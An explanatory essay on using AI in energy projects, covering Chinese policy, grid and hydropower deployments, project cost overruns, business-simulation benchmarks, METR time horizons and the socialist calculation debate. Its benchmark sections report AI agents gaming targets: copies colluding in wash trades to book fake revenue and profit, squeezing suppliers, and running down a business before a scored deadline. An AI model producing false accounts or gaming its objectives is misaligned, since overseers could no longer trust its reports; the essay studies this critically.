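China's central government has set targets for AI across the energy industry. The main document is *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), issued by the economic planning commission (NDRC) and the energy regulator (National Energy Administration). By 2027, the government wants at least five specialised large models in deep use in industries such as power grids, power generation, coal, and oil and gas. It also wants at least ten demonstration projects that others can copy, and 100 technical standards. By 2030,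 it wants China's energy AI to be among the best in the world.

The plan gives AI different amounts of authority for different jobs. In grid planning, AI is to forecast supply and demand, draft schemes and assist with decisions. For equipment maintenance, the plan calls for agents that can detect a problem, decide what to do and do it. In dispatch control, companies are only to "explore" using AI. This is sensible because a badly timed repair usually does less harm than mistakes in running the grid.

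The central authorities followed with an action plan in April 2026. According to Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026), it sets 2030 targets for using AI in energy and for supplying clean energy to AI computing. Meeting such targets would show that companies had adopted AI, which is easier to measure than improvements in the electricity system's cost or reliability.

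China Southern Power Grid, one of China's two main grid companies, demonstrated an AI agent called MegaWatt Yunrui at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The agent plans distribution networks, the lower-voltage lines that carry power to homes and businesses. China Southern Power Grid (2026) announced that in a live demonstration, the agent took ten minutes to produce a report that assessed risks and recommended a network layout.

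The ten minutes covers only writing the report. The company's announcement describes a demonstration of the agent giving advice, but includes no cost for the recommended network, no comparison with a plan by the company's engineers and no sign that anyone has built the network. A useful test would give the agent old planning problems and compare its recommendations with what the company built and how well that worked.

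An AI model is in operation at the Yalong River in Sichuan. The river's hydropower company launched it in July 2026 for a 10-gigawatt base that combines hydropower, wind and solar. The company expects to expand the base to 78 gigawatts by 2035. The model uses weather, river and other data for tasks that include forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and trading.

Forecasting how much water will flow into the reservoirs is a large part of this. Operators who underestimate the inflow may keep a reservoir too full and have to release water without generating power from it, while those who overestimate it may run the reservoir down and have less to use later. Duan Tong, who directs the company's hydrological information office, told Xinhua that the AI had cut inflow analysis and operation planning from one or two hours to roughly ten minutes. Duan also said forecasts had become around 5% more accurate.

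A ten-minute process would let operators revise the plan many times a day as the weather changes. The 5% accuracy figure could mean five percentage points or a twentieth of the previous figure. Both numbers come from the operator through Xinhua, the state news agency. Xinhua's report doesn't make clear whether staff approve each dispatch schedule, so the system could be advising them or making the decisions itself.

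### Minerals and construction sites

KoBold Metals, a Californian company, uses AI to search for copper and other metals. Its software combines old drilling records, maps and surveys into many possible pictures of the rock underground. It then looks for the drill hole that would best show which pictures are wrong. Geologists use this advice to decide where to drill.

KoBold's best-known project is Mingomba, in Zambia's Copperbelt. The company bought into it in 2022 and announced in early 2024 that its drilling had confirmed a very large deposit of high-grade copper. Earlier owners had already found copper there, so the project is better evidence that AI can help map a known deposit than that it can find a new one. Even then, a firm conclusion would require comparing the number of holes KoBold drilled with the number experienced geologists would have needed without AI. When KoBold raised $537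 million in January 2025, it did not yet have a working mine at Mingomba and hoped to start production in the early 2030s.

AI-assisted construction has even less of a record. In June 2025 The Nuclear Company, an American start-up, announced that it would pay the software company Palantir about $100 million over five years for a system to manage reactor construction. The system would track parts, documents and crews, and warn managers of delays before they held up other work, but managers would still direct construction. The Nuclear Company had no reactor under construction at the time, so there were no results to measure.

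### AI that acts without approval

Google first used an AI system to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres, and staff applied them. In 2018 Google reported that it had given the system direct control. Every five minutes the AI read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose those that would use the least energy within the safety limits. The local control system checked each instruction before applying it, and staff could take over at any time. Google put the average energy saving at about 30%.

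Rio Tinto has used driverless trucks to haul ore in Western Australia since 2008. The trucks steer without anyone approving each turn, but people still decide which ore to mine.

Virtual power plants bring this kind of automation to the public grid. A virtual power plant is software that coordinates many small devices, such as car batteries and air conditioners, so that together they can respond like a power station. Under China's 2025 plan, the software is to use the grid operator's orders and market information to generate control instructions for the devices.

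At a charging station in Chengdu, drivers can sell power from their cars back to the grid. Xinhua reports that they earned 2 or 3 yuan per kilowatt-hour at peak times in the summer of 2026. Once a virtual power plant controls the chargers, each driver will set a minimum range and battery level, and its AI will choose when to charge and discharge within those limits, without asking again each time the price changes.

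China's virtual power plants could adjust up to 20.4 gigawatts of supply and demand at the end of June 2026, nearly the capacity of the Three Gorges dam. AI may not control all of this, but a fault in software that coordinates so many devices could matter much more than one battery charging or discharging at the wrong time, because thousands of devices might malfunction in the same way at once.

### How far along a project AI has reached

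AI now has some role at most stages of an energy or mining project, but the role is often small or untested.

| Stage | Examples | Level and status |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a site | KoBold's drilling; GridSearch | Advise; KoBold's in use, GridSearch in development |
| Designing the network | China Southern Power Grid's agent | Advise; demonstrated |
| Applying to connect | HyperQ at PJM | Advise; in use |
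| Interconnection study | Duke Energy's agents | Advise; in use |
| Permits, land agreements and loans | None of the systems above | People decide |
| Construction | The Nuclear Company's software | Advise; announced in 2025 |
| Operation | Yalong River; Google's cooling; driverless trucks | Advise to execute; in use |

As with SunZia, permits and negotiations often delay a project longer than the engineering does. POWER Magazine's *PJM’s First Reformed Queue Cycle Draws 811 Projects, 220 GW* reports PJM's figures for the 103 gigawatts of projects that had signed connection agreements since 2020. By March 2026, only 23 gigawatts had entered service, and developers had withdrawn another 26. The remaining 54 gigawatts needed nothing more from PJM, but many of the projects were running late, and developers named permitting as their greatest obstacle. Faster interconnection studies would not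 help these projects, because theirs are already complete.

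## Do AI agents manage long projects better than people do?

Nobody has yet compared AI agents with people on a real dam, power station or transmission line. The argument for trying agents is mostly that people have managed such projects badly. Researchers have tested agents in simulated businesses. In the one test that included people, three beginners ended the year with more than three times as much money as the best AI.

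### The human record

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher, has spent decades building a database of the results of more than 16,000 large projects in 136 countries, going back to 1910. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both. Thought Economics quotes Flyvbjerg as saying that only 0.5% finished on budget and on time and delivered the promised benefits.

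That is a harsh standard, because a solar farm that costs 1% more than planned fails it just as a reactor at triple the price does. The average size of the overrun is more informative, and it varies enormously between technologies. These averages come from *How big energy projects get done*, an article about the database:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% |
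| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Fossil fuel plants | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Transmission lines | 8% |
| Solar power | 1% |

A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, and a crew that has installed the first few hundred knows how to install the rest. Each nuclear plant or dam is largely a custom design, so its builders have fewer chances to learn from repetition.

The averages cover only finished projects, not those that developers abandoned halfway. Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the decision to build, so his figures would exclude most of the 17 years that SunZia took. Other researchers cannot freely inspect the database.

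A project can run over budget and still be worthwhile. In 2021 Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester studied 2,062 public projects in 104 countries (Conversable Economist, 2021). The engineering magazine ENR reports in *Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'* that dams in this sample overran by 85% on average, but that forecasts of the benefits of power plants were fairly accurate. In about a fifth of cases, unexpectedly large benefits more than made up for the extra cost. The samples for benefits were small, however.

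Cost overruns differ between technologies, and this affects an AI planner's choices before construction begins. Suppose developers promise nuclear power at $6,000 per kilowatt and solar at $620. With average overruns, the nuclear plant would cost $13,200 per kilowatt and the solar farm about $626. An optimiser that uses the promised prices will tend to plan too much nuclear power, even if its arithmetic is correct.

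### Optimism, misrepresentation and the optimiser's curse

Flyvbjerg attributes bad forecasts to two main causes. The first is optimism bias, an honest mistake in which planners imagine the project going well and leave out most of what could go wrong. The second is strategic misrepresentation, in which a sponsor deliberately understates the cost or exaggerates the benefits because projects compete for money and the one that looks best on paper tends to get funded. Both produce the same low estimate, so an outsider often cannot tell which one caused it.

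Reference-class forecasting can help correct for optimism. Flyvbjerg developed it from work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster starts with how similar projects turned out, and only then considers what is special about this one.

Suppose a dam's engineers estimate that it will cost $2 billion, and ten comparable dams had cost overruns of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80, 100, 160 and 250%. The average overrun is 75%, but half of the dams stayed at or below 40%, because a few very large overruns raise the average. A government willing to accept a one-in-five chance of going over budget should add 100% and budget $4 billion, since eight of the ten dams had overruns of 100% or less. If it accepts an even chance, adding about 50% is enough.

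An AI could forecast large projects well. It could search thousands of old project records, find close matches for each tunnel or turbine, and update the forecast every week. It also has no career that depends on the project. But a language model may still learn to be too optimistic if its training text contains many more proposals than frank accounts of how the projects ended.

AI does much less to prevent strategic misrepresentation, because the sponsor usually chooses the inputs. A sponsor who dislikes the comparison with the ten dams can ask for one with five cheaper dams. AI may make this easier, since it can try hundreds of plausible comparisons in an afternoon and report the most favorable one. The obvious remedy, with or without AI, is for someone other than the sponsor to choose the reference class.

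Searching through many options creates another problem, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten possible routes for a power line would each actually cost $1 billion. The cost estimates are right on average, but each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20%. The lowest of the ten estimates will typically be about $690 million, so a planner who chooses that route and budgets for the estimate will run about 45% over budget, even if nobody was optimistic or dishonest. With 100 routes, the lowest estimate falls to about $500 million. An AI that compares thousands of routes is therefore more exposed to this problem than a team that compares five, unless it first adjusts each estimate towards the average for similar projects.

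### Agents in charge of simulated businesses

Simulations are a cheaper way to test how agents handle money over months. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), each agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising and pays for research that may take weeks to produce results. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), agents run a start-up for a year with $200,000, choosing contracts and assigning staff.

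*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year of online trading using the sales histories of 98,843 real products. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), agents run an export business that needs regulatory approval before it enters a market. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a separate agent runs each firm in a small coffee industry. Two farmers, two roasters and two retailers trade for 90 days, and the model under test runs one of the roasters.

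| Test | Best AI result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench, 500 days | $12.6 million in cash (best run) | Fixed rules: $15.8 million |
| YC-Bench, one year | $1.27 million (average) | Starting money: $200,000 |
| MerchantBench, 365 days | 59,460 yuan (average) | Three people: 217,610 yuan |
| Business Arena | $188,488 (average) | Strategy designed by experts: $436,195 |
| CoffeeBench, 90 days | $15,925 net income (average) | Fixed rules: $3,163 |

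MerchantBench is the only one of the five that directly compares agents with people. The best of 16 AI configurations, Qwen3.7-Max running in an agent program called Hermes, ended with 27.3% of the human average, even though the three people had never run an online shop. Experienced merchants might have done better, and three people is a very small sample.

The people won by filling more orders, 9,442 compared with 1,929 for the best AI, though their profit margin was lower. They also acted in every scheduled decision window, while most agents became less active as the year went on. One agent running on Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 windows. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, and cut its range from 47 products to three.

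In a simpler agent program, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed active almost all year and made nearly as many tool calls as the people, but still ended with less than a fifth of their money. The people moved to more expensive products as their cash grew, and followed the seasons more closely.

In two of the tests, even the best agents lost to programs that follow a strategy written in advance. The simple program in CEO-Bench, which uses fixed prices and a narrow choice of customers, beat the best run of all 16 models. Only three models ever finished with more than their starting cash. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the rules in the simulator and reported the best. Pan and colleagues designed a far more elaborate program for Business Arena, which keeps updating its estimates of demand to coordinate prices, advertising and restocking. It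 uses only information available to the agents. A firm that can write down a strategy this good may not need an agent to make every decision.

Newer models appear to be stronger. CoffeeBench tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are more recent than any model in the other four tests, and both earned more than four times as much as the fixed rules. MerchantBench used GPT-5.6 Sol and other models from the first half of 2026, so the best current agents might well get closer to the human result, but nobody has published that comparison.

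Part of Sonnet's success came at the expense of its suppliers. It offered farmers an average of 15% less than their asking price, and they gradually lowered their prices. Sugiura and colleagues describe its lead as largely a transfer from the farmers, since they had only two roasters to sell to. An agent that bought land for a power line in the same way could come in under budget by paying landowners less, which would look like good management in the project's accounts.

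### One run, and what counts at the end

An AI agent that does well in one run can fail in another, which average and best results don't show. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run of CEO-Bench with $11.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two at around day 190. In Business Arena, 51% of all runs lost money. This matters more for a dam than for a benchmark, because a region can't restart a dam project the way a researcher can restart a simulation.

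Some of the best results in CEO-Bench also depended on when the simulation ended. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol had let its customer base shrink to nothing by day 420 of 500. This was reasonable because the score counted only the cash on hand on the last day. The manager of a power station could do something similar by cutting maintenance in the last years of a contract. A 50-year project needs an objective that includes the plant's condition at handover, and someone has to decide how much that condition is worth.

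In YC-Bench, about a third of the contracts on offer come from clients who greatly increase the amount of work after the agent accepts, making the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from its own failures, and it sees only its last 20 turns, so it has to write their names in a notebook or risk repeating the mistake. In two thirds of the runs, the agent never recorded a list of clients to avoid, and He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to these clients. An agent that keeps accepting such contracts would be a poor judge of contractors' bids.

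Some agents also had trouble with permits. In Business Arena, agents running on MiniMax M2.5 broke the approval rules an average of 22.7 times per run and paid $51,750 in fines, out of starting capital of $80,000. Agents running on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 paid no fines. The approvals were simple compared with SunZia's, since an agent only had to find out which ones it needed, apply early and wait.

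### Inflated accounts under pressure

Large projects have many targets, such as finishing a foundation by March or spending a grant before it expires. Sugiura and colleagues tested how agents respond to one. They told both roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or lose their jobs, and said that profit would not affect the evaluation and that each agent could choose its own method. No model had earned that much in 30 days without a target.

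GPT-6 Astra ran the first roaster. When another copy of it ran the second, the two sold each other the same kind of coffee at absurd prices in all three runs. In one run, each bought 30 kilograms from the other at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each booked $30,000 of revenue, but neither was better off. Kimi K3.1 Pro joined such schemes in all three of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did in two of three. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every time.

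Replacing the revenue target with one for net income did not solve the problem. Two copies of GPT-6 Astra sold each other a single kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. Each recorded its sale as profit and kept its purchase on the books as stock worth $12,000. One of them then turned down orders from retailers because filling them would have meant roasting the $12,000 kilogram. When the simulation revalued stock at market prices at the end of each run, this pair made inflated trades in one run out of three instead of all three, and the others stopped making them.

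No tested agent did any of this when told only to maximise net income. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, also stopped the inflated trades. The agents then pursued the target in other ways, such as selling below cost. The samples were small, and the instructions came close to encouraging the behaviour, but managers of construction projects sometimes receive similar instructions. A badly chosen target was enough to make the agents produce false accounts, whether or not they had aims of their own.

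This resembles strategic misrepresentation by human sponsors, but they rarely leave as complete a record as the agents do. An investigator can read every message the agents exchanged and rerun the test with a different target.

### What the time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how long a task an AI can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

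P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the AI succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of a task, and the AI itself usually finishes much faster than a person would.

In early 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide partly because only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's expanded set would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. The 12-hour figure is therefore more useful as a documented benchmark than as a limit on current models.

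Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve quickly on tasks with answers a computer can check, but did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

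The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

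If the horizon kept doubling every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives, it would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to 34,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work, by about the end of 2029. That would still not mean that an AI could deliver a whole project such as SunZia.

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, whereas SunZia involved thousands of people and years of negotiation. METR points out that 1,000 one-hour problems do not add up to a 1,000-hour task. Much of project management consists of short jobs that affect one another, and the hard part is noticing when a change to one has spoiled another.

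A success rate of 50% is also far too low for a chain of decisions. If a project depends on ten steps and an AI gets each right 80% of the time, it gets all ten right only 11% of the time. With 100 steps at 99% each, it gets them all right 37% of the time. Real managers catch and repair many errors, so a project with good checks would succeed more often than this. A manager's ability to notice mistakes can therefore matter more than the length of the task.

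Results in software may not carry over to other work, either. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when an AI had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Ramez Naam, a critic of such extrapolations, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. If that is true inside AI companies, whose work is largely software, the gap is likely to be wider on a building site.

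### From a shop to a dam

The simulated businesses are closer to project management than METR's tasks are, because early decisions limit later ones. But mistakes in them are easier to notice and correct than mistakes in a large construction project. In MerchantBench, an agent can change course 730 times in a year, and most orders settle soon enough for it to learn from them. A dam's designers choose the site once, and they may not know for decades whether they judged the river's flow or the build-up of silt correctly.

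The simulations also give each agent one undisputed goal, which is to end with as much money as possible. SunZia's developers had to satisfy lenders, landowners, the military and people worried about harm to cranes, and no single measure could settle the disagreements among these groups.

These tests could also underestimate how well AI would do on a real project. Most of the agents worked alone, with general-purpose tools and no colleagues to question a strange decision. A utility would have engineers check its agent's work and would give the agent an optimiser, which made the designs in Huang and colleagues' tests much cheaper. On balance, the simulations are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they would fail on a dam. Anyone considering an agent for a real project could first check whether it stops pursuing its task, forgets which contractors are unreliable or games its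 targets.

### A fair trial on real projects

Testing an AI on completed projects is the cheapest way to start. Researchers could give it the documents that existed on the day of approval and ask it to forecast the final cost and opening date. They would then compare its forecast with the sponsor's and with a plain reference-class forecast, which can be made from a spreadsheet of past overruns. The second comparison is essential because almost any method might beat an optimistic sponsor, and a reference-class forecast costs very little. The projects must have finished after the AI's training data ends, or that data may include the answers.

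Forecasting is only part of management, so the next step would be an experiment on new projects. A utility with hundreds of similar jobs, such as rebuilding substations, could assign AI planners to some of them at random. The remaining teams would use reference-class forecasts without AI. Before work began, an independent auditor would fix the budgets, the AI's level of authority and the measures of success, including safety, quality and payments to landowners. Abandoned projects would have to be counted, or either group could improve its average by giving up on its worst jobs.

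A common rule of thumb gives the number of projects each group needs as

n ≈ 16 (s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation of overruns and d is the difference the trial should be able to detect. If overruns on substations have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, detecting a 10-point improvement takes 144 projects in each group. A large utility, or several together, could manage that. For dams, with a standard deviation of perhaps 100 points, even a 25-point improvement would take 256 in each group. No government will build 512 dams for an experiment.

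It would be easiest to test AI agents on solar farms because developers build so many, but solar farms have an average overrun of only 1%, so there is little left to save. Nuclear plants and dams have the most room for improvement, but they are far too rare for a randomised trial.

On those projects, an AI could work alongside the managers but have no authority. Every three months it would submit sealed forecasts of spending and progress, along with the decisions it would make, for an auditor to open later. A ten-year project would produce 40 rounds of forecasts to score, so the sponsor would learn long before the project ended whether the AI predicted problems earlier than the managers did. The auditor still could not tell whether the AI's decisions would have turned out better, because nobody would have carried them out.

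## Could one planner ever know enough?

An AI that forecast a dam's cost perfectly could still be wrong to build it, if the cement and labour would have done more good elsewhere. Judging that takes knowledge of the rest of the economy, and some economists think no single planner can ever have enough of it. Economists have argued about this since 1920 in the socialist calculation debate. It began over state ownership, but much of it applies to any planner that replaces many independent buyers and sellers, including an AI.

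### Comparing a dam with a coal mine

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). In one example, he asked how a community should choose between using a river to make electricity and extending a coal mine. Both need long chains of labour, materials and machines.

Suppose a dam and a mine would supply the same amount of power. The dam needs 5 million hours of labour and 200,000 tonnes of cement, and the mine needs 3 million hours and 20,000 tonnes of steel. The planner needs a common unit, such as money, to compare labour, cement and steel. With labour at $30 an hour, cement at $150 a tonne and steel at $1,000 a tonne, the dam costs $180 million and the mine $110 million. If other builders badly needed steel and bid its price up to $5,000, the mine would cost $190 million, and the planner could tell that the dam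 was the better choice without knowing who those builders were.

Mises argued that this comparison becomes impossible once the state owns every steel mill and cement works, because nobody bids for steel or cement any more. He granted that the planners might know exactly what people wanted to consume, but argued that they would still not know the cheapest way to make it. Counting hours of labour would not help, since two products can take the same labour and use very different amounts of scarce material. Having a state coal company charge a state iron company for coal would not help either, because Mises thought a real price could form only between parties that owned what they traded.

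He wrote that state and city firms in 1920 could still calculate because they bought and sold in the markets around them.

### A computer for the equations

Economists had already shown that simultaneous equations could describe an efficient socialist economy. Critics replied that nobody could solve the thousands of equations required. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed finding prices by trial and error instead. A planning board would start with arbitrary prices, raise the price of anything in short supply, lower the price of anything in surplus, and repeat until supply matched demand.

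Three decades later, in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that his answer would now be simpler: "so what's the trouble?" He argued that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and he described the market as an old, slow computing device. But he conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer.

The size of the planning problem is an obstacle, but limited computing power alone is a weak reason to think that planning must fail. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) examines the problem with computational complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size. A standard worst-case bound for linear programming grows with roughly the 3.5th power of the number of variables, so ten times as many products could take about 3,000 times as much computing. Most products need only a few inputs, which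 usually makes real cases much easier than the worst case, and computers keep getting cheaper.

Lange also pointed out that today's prices reflect today's equipment, and that a large investment changes them. In the earlier example of a region that runs on gas, the daytime price is more than twice the cost of solar. Developers who looked only at that price might build twice as much solar as the region could use. Lange therefore wanted planners to calculate future shadow prices with an optimiser and use those to decide on long-term investments. Utilities now do something similar with capacity expansion models.

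### Knowledge that nobody has collected

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945), another Austrian economist, argued that no planner could have complete data, though he accepted that a planner who did would face only a problem of logic. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics leave this knowledge out because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in location and quality. In a later text on Econlib, Mises made the same point about coal, writing that the director of an economy has to deal with thousands of separate pits, each with its own methods and quality of coal.

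Hayek thought prices let people benefit from this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users worldwide use less, though hardly any of them know about the mine. Hayek wrote that even a single mind with all the data would need a number like a price for each resource, or it would have to rework the whole plan after every small change. An optimiser's shadow prices are numbers of this kind. Hayek and Lange agreed that a planner needs something like prices, but disagreed about whether anyone could calculate them without a market.

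AI helps more with some of this knowledge than with the rest. A database could hold the position of every idle crane and the quality of coal in every pit, if the owners reported them honestly. Tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot easily write down, is harder to collect. An experienced driller may sense that a bit is about to jam without being able to explain how, although a model trained on sensor readings might learn to predict it. Before anyone makes an offer, no sensor can record the lowest price a rancher would accept for a strip of land, because the rancher may not have decided.

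The AI company Thinking Machines supported this argument in July 2026, when it cited Hayek and wrote that gathering knowledge for one centralised intelligence faces the same difficulty as central planning. DBx (2026) quotes the passage from the Wall Street Journal.

The Soviet collapse persuaded many economists that Mises and Hayek had been right. *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, by Boettke, Candela and Truitt, quotes the socialist economist Robert Heilbroner, who conceded in 1990 that Mises was right. But the collapse was a poor test of their argument, because Soviet planners had slow computers and bad data and answered to a dictatorship. It doesn't show whether a modern planner without some of these problems would also fail.

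Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) argue in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* that the question is still open. They separate deciding what to produce from finding the best way to produce it, and think better computing could help with the second. This distinction is useful in energy, where planners can forecast electricity use far better than they could forecast demand for every kind of shoe.

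### Chile's telex network

People in this debate often cite Chile's Project Cybersyn as an attempt at planning by computer. Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over many of the country's largest firms and needed a way to manage them. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, the government brought in the British management theorist Stafford Beer in 1971. Factories were to send production figures by telex, a network of linked teleprinters, to a single mainframe computer. Software would flag unusual changes, a simulator would test economic policies, and officials would meet in a futuristic operations room.

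The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and the government used it to direct fuel and vehicles to where they were most needed. The rest of Cybersyn achieved little. In the notes *Project Cybersyn* (2022), the statistician Cosma Shalizi concludes that the software's warnings came too late to be useful and that the screens in the operations room showed hand-drawn slides. Even if finished, Cybersyn would have been a dashboard, which shows where something may be wrong and leaves people to find the remedy. A military coup ended the project in September 1973. Cybersyn never replaced the market or tried to calculate a plan, so it is not evidence for either side.

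### Who should own the wind farms?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the most precise recent argument that AI favours central control. Its model has two local managers and a headquarters. The paper's example is a chain of cafés, but the model applies equally well to two wind farms that share a power line.

First, the three parties agree on who will own the wind farms. Then each puts in effort that no contract can fully specify. A manager might learn how the local wind wears out the gearboxes, while headquarters works out a joint maintenance schedule. Finally, they produce power and divide the proceeds. Each party bears the whole cost of its effort but receives only part of the benefit, so they all put in too little. An arrangement that strengthens their incentives therefore raises the total benefit.

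The model divides the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it adds by joining, taken over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time. The two managers cannot cooperate without headquarters, so a manager who arrives before headquarters works alone, which happens in half of the orders. In a sixth of the orders, the manager joins only headquarters, and in the remaining third, the manager joins both headquarters and the other manager.

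Ownership affects what each party could do without the others. A manager who owns a wind farm has something to fall back on if talks with headquarters fail, and a manager who owns nothing does not. Two numbers then decide the result:

- λ (lambda) is the gain from joint direction. If λ is 2, a little extra effort is worth twice as much when headquarters brings both wind farms to the partnership as when there is only one.
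- α (alpha) is how much a manager can achieve alone. If α is 0.2, extra effort is worth a fifth as much without headquarters as with it.

Let v be the value of a little extra effort when a manager works with headquarters and one wind farm. A manager's reward for that effort includes a third of what it adds to the full group, and this part is the same whoever owns the farms. The other part is

- v/6 + αv/2 if the managers own the wind farms
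- λv/6 if headquarters owns both

The second is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Central ownership also gives headquarters at least as much reason to make an effort, so central ownership is better overall above this threshold.

| | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for λ | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Manager's reward per $1 of v, local ownership | $0.27 | $0.57 |
| Manager's reward per $1 of v, central ownership with λ = 2 | $0.33 | $0.33 |

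α might be 0.2 for a wind farm that can hardly sell power without the shared line, and 0.8 for a copper mine that can sell to anyone. If λ is 2, central ownership is better for the wind farms. The mines' managers would make less effort under central ownership, but it can still be better for the mines if the headquarters' own effort matters enough, because meeting the threshold is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

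### When knowledge can move

In the model so far, headquarters can use the wind farms as well as the managers can. To capture Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suppose that each manager has local knowledge that only the manager can hold, and that the manager's farm is worthless without it.

Even if headquarters now owns both farms, when it works with only one manager it can't use the other farm, because it lacks the knowledge to run it. The gain from joint direction therefore no longer affects the bargaining. A manager's reward falls to v/6 under central ownership and stays at v/6 + αv/2 under local ownership, while headquarters' incentives are the same in both cases. Local ownership is then better whenever managers can achieve anything alone, however large λ is.

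AI changes this result if it can record the knowledge. Headquarters can then own the knowledge together with the wind farm, and the 1 + 3α condition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways AI could record such knowledge: software can read old paper records, models can learn an expert's habits from recordings of the expert at work, and AI can find patterns that no employee noticed.

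A larger version of the model adds a limit on attention. There are N managers, and headquarters can handle only K of their sites. Central ownership is better if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

With 100 sites and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle ten of them needs λ above about 12. If AI lets it handle all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2.

Businesses have been centralizing decisions for decades. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores by satellite, and headquarters decided what each one would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of this happened before modern AI, and cheap imports or mergers could explain part of the rise in market share. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect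 people to keep making some decisions, because rare situations leave too little data to learn from or because the law requires it.

The model concerns who should own things, a narrower question than whether a planner can know enough. Once all three parties work together, the same effort produces the same output whoever owns the wind farms, so ownership changes only how hard they try. A headquarters could be far above the threshold and still choose the wrong place for a wind farm.

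### What the critics would say to the model

Boettke and Candela (2023) argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* that computation cannot replace discovery through competition. Rival firms try different methods, and profits and losses show which wasted resources. The model cannot represent this process because it has only one headquarters and a fixed relationship between effort and output. This gap is serious for a planner running a whole economy, but smaller for one running a company such as Walmart, which has competitors.

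A planner could try to imitate competition by paying ten teams to develop ten designs for a turbine. But it would still decide which ten ideas got money and when to stop paying. In a market, an inventor rejected by one investor can go to another. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* argues that AI cannot replace entrepreneurs at all, because they set new goals and AI systems pursue given ones. That is a risky prediction, but even if AI systems became excellent entrepreneurs, a thousand of them competing with their own money would be a market. Better AI strengthens the case for one planner only if it helps the centre more than it helps everyone else, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that it can favour local managers over the centre when headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to send to them.

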